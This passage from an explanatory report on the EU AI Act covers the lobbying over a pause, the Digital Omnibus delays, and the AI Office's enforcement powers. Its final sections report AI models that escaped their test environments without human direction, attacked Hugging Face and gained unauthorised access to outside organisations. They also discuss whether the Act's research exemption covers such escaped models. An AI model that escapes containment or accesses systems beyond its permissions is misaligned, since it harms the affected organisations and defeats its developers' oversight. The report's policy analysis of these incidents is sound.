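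Some of the simplifications would save very little. The German AI Association had campaigned to end the registration of certain systems that the Act exempts from the high-risk category. The Commission calculated that this would save at most €148,500 a year across the EU. But removing the duty to train staff could save up to €223 million, because the duty applied to every company that used AI.

The 2021 estimates do not cover the rules for general-purpose models, which lawmakers added later. They therefore cannot settle Meta's or Google's complaints.

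### Does the Act hold European AI back?

The Commission's staff admitted in November 2025 that they had "no reliable calculations" of what the Act cost businesses, since most of it did not yet apply. Even accurate compliance costs would not show how many products companies had delayed, abandoned or launched elsewhere. The Act also cannot have caused whatever lag existed before 2024, because it did not yet apply. It may have discouraged investment in advance, but the Commission's surveys mostly asked companies about difficulties and costs.

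The companies' letter cites Mario Draghi, the former Italian prime minister who wrote a 2024 report on European competitiveness. In September 2025, he joined the calls for a pause (Nugent, 2025, *Draghi joins calls to pause EU AI Act*). In his speech that day, he called the Act a source of uncertainty and cited research that the GDPR had raised the cost of data for EU firms by about 20% compared with American ones (Draghi, 2025, *Mario Draghi in Brussels*). That research is evidence that digital regulation can put European companies at a disadvantage, but the GDPR applies much more broadly than the AI Act's high-risk rules.

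Draghi blamed more than regulation. In the same speech he called for direct European investment in a few large technology projects, and his 2024 report also discusses expensive energy, a shortage of venture capital and the fragmented European market. The group behind the letter wants more capital, talent and modern infrastructure as well as simpler rules. In Paris, von der Leyen announced €200 billion in AI investments, including €20 billion for very large computing centres. Both sides treated a lack of investment as part of the problem, though none of this shows how much each cause contributes.

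The evidence supports the claim that high-risk rules without standards would be expensive, particularly for small companies with few procedures in place, but not that the Act explains Europe's lag in AI. A better test would compare investment and product launches in high-risk fields with those in similar unregulated fields, before and after the rules apply. Researchers cannot yet make that comparison because lawmakers have since postponed the high-risk rules.

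## The case for keeping the timetable, and what the Commission did

On 9 July 2025, six days after the companies published their letter, 43 organisations and nine individual experts asked the Commission not to delay or reopen the AI Act. EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, published their appeal. The signatories included Amnesty International, the European consumer organisation BEUC and a federation of public service unions.

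### The case against delay

The high-risk rules protect people who usually have no say in whether software assesses them, such as job applicants, pupils and asylum seekers. If the rules start later, a vendor can keep selling a CV-sorting tool without meeting the Act's requirements on data quality, accuracy and human oversight. In Amnesty International's 2026 *Open Letter*, 40 organisations warned that the planned amendments would leave people without timely protection from systems such as biometric identification and AI in schools.

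These people would still have some protection, because data protection and anti-discrimination law apply regardless of the AI Act. But under Article 111, a high-risk system already on the market when the rules begin is generally exempt until its maker changes the design significantly, and the Commission's proposal for a delay moved that cut-off along with the dates. A hiring tool launched in mid-2027, which would have had to comply from its first day under the original timetable, could therefore stay outside the rules for years.

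Delay is also unfair to companies that prepared. A firm that redesigned its product for August 2026 has paid for work that a slower competitor can put off, and both will remember this when the next deadline approaches. Consumer groups and other NGOs had warned of this effect. The unfairness was probably limited, because few companies could have finished preparing without technical standards, and those that started early keep most of the benefit. Nobody has published a count of the firms that were ready.

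EDRi's co-signatories were angriest that a pause would reward companies for the late standards, which they blamed mainly on industry. The evidence for this blame is thin. The letter cites research on industry's influence over standards by Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group that also signed it, but influence over a standard does not prove that companies delayed it. The signatories had better grounds to fear that a short delay would lead to something larger. The Commission's first "omnibus", a package of amendments presented as simplification, had greatly weakened EU laws on corporate sustainability, and the European Ombudsman was investigating how the Commission had prepared it.

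In September 2025, EDRi, AlgorithmWatch and other groups wrote to Commission Executive Vice President Henna Virkkunen. According to Biometric Update's *Digital rights groups urge EU to implement AI Act according to schedule*, they complained that the Commission's unresponsiveness was making national governments hesitate and said each further delay put people's rights and the EU's credibility at risk.

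Some members of the European Parliament also warned against "dangerous" moves to water down the AI rules, according to a Financial Times report cited in EDRi's letter. In its final vote in June 2026, Parliament approved the amendments by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions. More than a third of the members who took part did not support them, but the totals do not show why, and some may have wanted deeper cuts.

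### From Paris to the refusal to pause

The Commission began to change course well before the companies wrote to it. On 11 February 2025, the day von der Leyen promised in Paris to cut red tape, the Commission listed the AI Liability Directive for withdrawal in its annual work programme. This separate proposal would have harmonised the rules under which people harmed by AI can claim compensation. Sources give different dates for the withdrawal because the Commission announced it in February but completed it only in October. EDRi's letter already called it a "recent withdrawal" in July.

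The AI Continent Action Plan followed on 9 April. It focused mostly on investment in computing, data and skills, but it also promised a help desk for companies with questions about the Act. The Commission began asking businesses where the rules caused them difficulty, but the Act itself did not change. The European Parliament's research service (EPRS, 2025) saw a tension in this policy because the Commission had to turn the Act's general rules into detailed technical ones while trying to simplify them, and its priorities had shifted since lawmakers adopted the Act.

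Governments were also discussing a pause by then. EDRi's letter cites a Euractiv report of 4 June that Poland, which chaired the Council of the EU (where national ministers meet), had suggested pausing the timetable.

On 4 July, the day after the companies' letter, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier told reporters that "there is no stop the clock". Reuters' *Artificial intelligence rules to go ahead, no pause, EU Commission says* (2025) reported that several EU countries, as well as companies, had pressed for a pause. Regnier's reason was that the deadlines were in a legal text. That was true but did not answer the companies, who had asked the Commission to propose changing the text. Only the Commission could propose a change, and Parliament and the Council would then have to agree to it.

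His refusal also left room for some concessions. Agence Europe's *Despite appeal from industry, European Commission not opening door* described it as a refusal of a "generalised" grace period "at this stage". The Decoder's *No grace period, no pause* (2025) reported that the EU still planned to ease some burdens on smaller companies, such as reporting requirements.

### The Digital Omnibus on AI

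The Commission proposed the delay on 19 November 2025, four and a half months after Regnier's statement. Its draft tied the start of the high-risk rules to the availability of standards, with fixed dates by which they would apply regardless. Parliament and the Council kept only the fixed dates. They reached a deal on 7 May 2026, which Parliament approved on 16 June and the Council on 29 June.

Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) gives the official title as Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of 8 July 2026, a date later than the Council's vote. The regulation entered into force on 27 July, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. The original high-risk rules would have begun to apply six days later.

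| Rules | Original start | New start | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-risk uses such as hiring, education and border control | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 | 16 months |
| High-risk AI built into products such as lifts and toys | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 | 12 months |
| National "sandboxes", where companies test AI under a regulator's supervision | 2 August 2026 | 2 August 2027 | 12 months |
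| Machine-readable marks on AI-generated content, for systems already on the market | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2026 | 4 months |
| General-purpose AI models | 2 August 2025 | Unchanged | None |

Council of the EU's *Artificial Intelligence*, the press release on the final vote, describes most of the other changes:

- **Sexual images:** The Act now prohibits AI practices that generate sexual or intimate images of real people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. The ban covers "nudifier" apps, which remove the clothes from a photograph, and took effect on 2 December 2026.
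- **Machinery:** The Act no longer applies directly to products under the EU's machinery law. The Commission can add health and safety requirements for high-risk AI to that law instead.
- **Other products:** Where the law on medical devices, toys, lifts or boats has AI requirements similar to the Act's, the Commission can limit the Act's application in those cases. It must also publish guidance on how makers of such products can comply at the lowest cost.
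- **Supervision:** National authorities, not the AI Office, supervise some systems built by the same company as the underlying model, in areas such as law enforcement, border management, the courts and finance.

Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) adds that companies have a wider legal basis for using sensitive personal data to detect bias. This addresses the mismatch with the GDPR that Commission staff described in November.

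The Commission also proposed ending the registration of systems whose providers decide for themselves that they are not high-risk. Parliament and the Council both restored the requirement in their negotiating positions, but Amnesty and its co-signatories objected that the public database would omit the reason for each exemption and the countries where the system was on sale.

### Was there "no sign" of a delay?

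Chan reported the companies' request for a two-year postponement in an Associated Press article on 10 July 2025, and added that "there was no sign that Brussels was prepared to stop the clock."

For general-purpose models, the sentence remained accurate. The rules began to apply on 2 August 2025 and the Commission's enforcement powers began a year later, both as scheduled in 2024. Officials offered only informal leniency. A source told Euronews that companies signing the code would not have to comply fully on the first day, and IAPP's *European Commission holds firm on AI Act implementation timeline* reported that the Commission was considering whether to delay the code's implementation until the end of 2025.

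On the day Chan's story appeared, Kroet (2025), in *EU waiting for companies to sign delayed AI Code*, cited a source who said the Commission was considering delaying only the high-risk rules if the standards were not ready in time. The Polish suggestion in June was also a sign of a possible delay, at least if "Brussels" includes the national governments that meet there.

Chan had good reasons to write what he did. The Commission's spokesman had publicly refused a pause six days earlier, while Kroet's source was anonymous and described only a possibility. Chan may also have filed his story before her article appeared. He was describing the situation that day, without predicting what the Commission would do in November.

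His story uses "the regulations" to cover both the rules on models and the rules on high-risk uses. A manager at a company selling recruitment software could easily have concluded that August 2026 was fixed, when that was the date most likely to move. One more clause separating the two sets of rules would have prevented this. The companies got no delay to the rules on models, and 16 of the 24 months they wanted for high-risk uses.

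### Simplification, surrender or borrowed time

The Commission presents the omnibus as simplification. In *EU agrees to simplify AI rules to boost innovation* (2026), it said the new dates would help ensure that standards and other tools were in place before the rules began, and that the Act would keep its benefits for safety and fundamental rights. The changes for machinery do simplify the rules, since manufacturers no longer have to apply two overlapping laws directly. For medical devices and toys, simplification is still only a possibility, because companies must wait for the Commission to decide where the Act overlaps with other rules.

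Civil society groups see the Commission's changes as a surrender. Amnesty and its co-signatories complained that the Commission had gone far beyond the "technical changes" it was supposed to make, without an impact assessment or adequate public consultation. This procedural criticism is serious, particularly because the Commission's staff admitted they had no reliable figures for what the Act cost businesses.

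But the timing does not suggest that the companies' letter or American pressure started the process. The Council's release traces the simplification agenda to October 2024, when EU leaders called for action on the reports by Draghi and another former Italian prime minister, Enrico Letta. The leaders called for a "simplification revolution" that November, three months before Vance spoke in Paris. Lobbying may still have influenced which rules the Commission chose to postpone, but the largest American developers had the most to gain from a pause in the model rules and did not get one. The process also ended with a new ban, which would have been unlikely if the Commission had simply given in.

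A third reading is that lawmakers delayed the rules but changed little in them. The vendor of recruitment software has 16 more months to comply, but will then face largely the same requirements on data, documentation and human oversight. The companies had wanted lawmakers to use a pause to simplify the rules, and lawmakers mostly did not do so for this vendor. The fixed dates also do not guarantee that the standards will be ready. If the standards are late again, the vendor will be in the same position in December 2027 as it would have been in August 2026, and the Commission will face the same calls for a delay.

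This third interpretation fits the stand-alone high-risk systems best. The missing standards were a real problem, and extra time was a reasonable response, but Parliament and the Council removed the one feature of the Commission's draft that tied the delay to the missing standards. Groups that opposed the delay warned that one postponement would make the next one easier, which is a fair point here.

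### Enforcement against model providers

Since 2 August 2026, the AI Office has been able to enforce the rules on general-purpose models. It normally starts by asking for information. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* explains that a company that does not answer a formal request can receive a second one and then a fine. The Commission can also evaluate a model itself or ask for specific safety measures.

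People disagree about how much force these powers have. Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, told MLex (2026) that the AI Office cannot keep a model off the European market and that fines are the most it can impose. He is right about the final sanction, but Article 93 allows the Commission to ask a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and it can fine a provider that ignores the request. A company with large revenues in Europe therefore has a financial reason to comply.

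Staffing may be a tighter limit. The Next Web's *Europe gets its AI enforcement powers on Sunday* reported 36 people in the unit responsible, and Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office* reported 40 people in total working on AI safety. Both figures are well below the 100 that the chairs of the code's safety chapter had asked for. The AI Office has outside help, including a panel of 60 independent experts, and the European Commission has opened a confidential channel for whistleblowers at AI companies. Even so, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) reported that by October 2026 the Commission was facing criticism over the pace and resourcing of enforcement.

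The Commission used its powers for the first time in late August. Virkkunen told Euractiv that it had asked some developers of the most advanced models how they protected those models from theft by people or by AI, how much access they gave outside evaluators, and how they monitored use after release. It also asked more than 30 companies how they complied with EU copyright rules. Many had published no summary of their training data, or only one with little detail.

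By then, the safety questions had become urgent. In July, OpenAI disclosed that unreleased models had left their closed test environment without human direction and attacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. Anthropic then disclosed that a model had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations during testing. In September, Google reported that a Gemini model had entered three companies' systems in a cybersecurity test (Soares, 2026, *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*). That month, Euronews' *Von der Leyen calls for pacing frontier AI models* (2026) reported that von der Leyen, who had promised less red tape 19 months earlier, was now calling for developers to pace their work on the most advanced models.

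Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported on 14 October that the Commission was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic. Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, relays its account that both companies had voluntarily handed over documents, which the AI Office found insufficient. It is unclear whether the Office then sent new requests or whether the requests in question were those from August. The topics Virkkunen listed in a speech that day closely match those she had given Euractiv.

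On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic. The investigations could open that month or slip to January, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). A spokesperson confirmed only that the Commission had sent requests for information and was assessing the replies. As of 6 December, the Commission had announced neither a formal investigation nor a finding that either company had broken the Act.

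### The research exemption

Any case would have to deal with Article 2(8), which exempts research, testing and development before a model or system goes on the market or into service, but does not exempt testing in real-world conditions. Lawmakers wrote the article for companies that test a product in a laboratory or, with safeguards, among the public, and did not provide for a laboratory test that reaches the public by accident.

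Scannell thinks the Act plainly does not cover development and testing. He told Euronews, in remarks reproduced in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), that it is "a bit of a stretch" to say that an escaped agent has entered service. An anonymous Commission official told Euronews that the Commission would not enforce the Act in the testing phase, but could once a model had escaped and affected the EU market. The official gave Hugging Face as an example, and Euronews noted that the incident had affected customers in the EU.

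The Act's wording supports Scannell, at least for unreleased models. Companies put products on the market deliberately, and nobody at OpenAI decided to supply a model to Hugging Face. The exception for real-world testing does not fit easily either, because the Act defines such testing as a planned exercise to gather data. The law's purpose gives more support to the Commission's position. It would be odd if a company had to guard against loss of control in a model it sells but had no duties when it lost control of a more capable, unreleased one. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for stricter AI rules, made a similar point to MLex when he rejected the idea of a "regulatory black hole" for escaped agents.

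The Commission could apply the Act in two other ways. First, it told MLex that a company's internal use of a model might count as placing it on the market. Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, similarly argues that the Act applies once a company deploys a system internally. This would avoid the question of escape, but the Commission would have to show that the companies were using the models, not just testing them. Second, it could apply the Act to models already on sale, because the exemption ends when a model reaches the market. If any of the models in Anthropic's tests was already available to customers, Anthropic would find it harder than OpenAI to rely on Article 2(8).

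Sergey Lagodinsky, a Green member of the European Parliament who helped negotiate the Act, wants the Commission to settle its interpretation soon. He told MLex that the Commission's plan to assess each incident separately was "not enough for legal certainty". He said lawmakers would need to update the Act if the exemption does cover escaped models.
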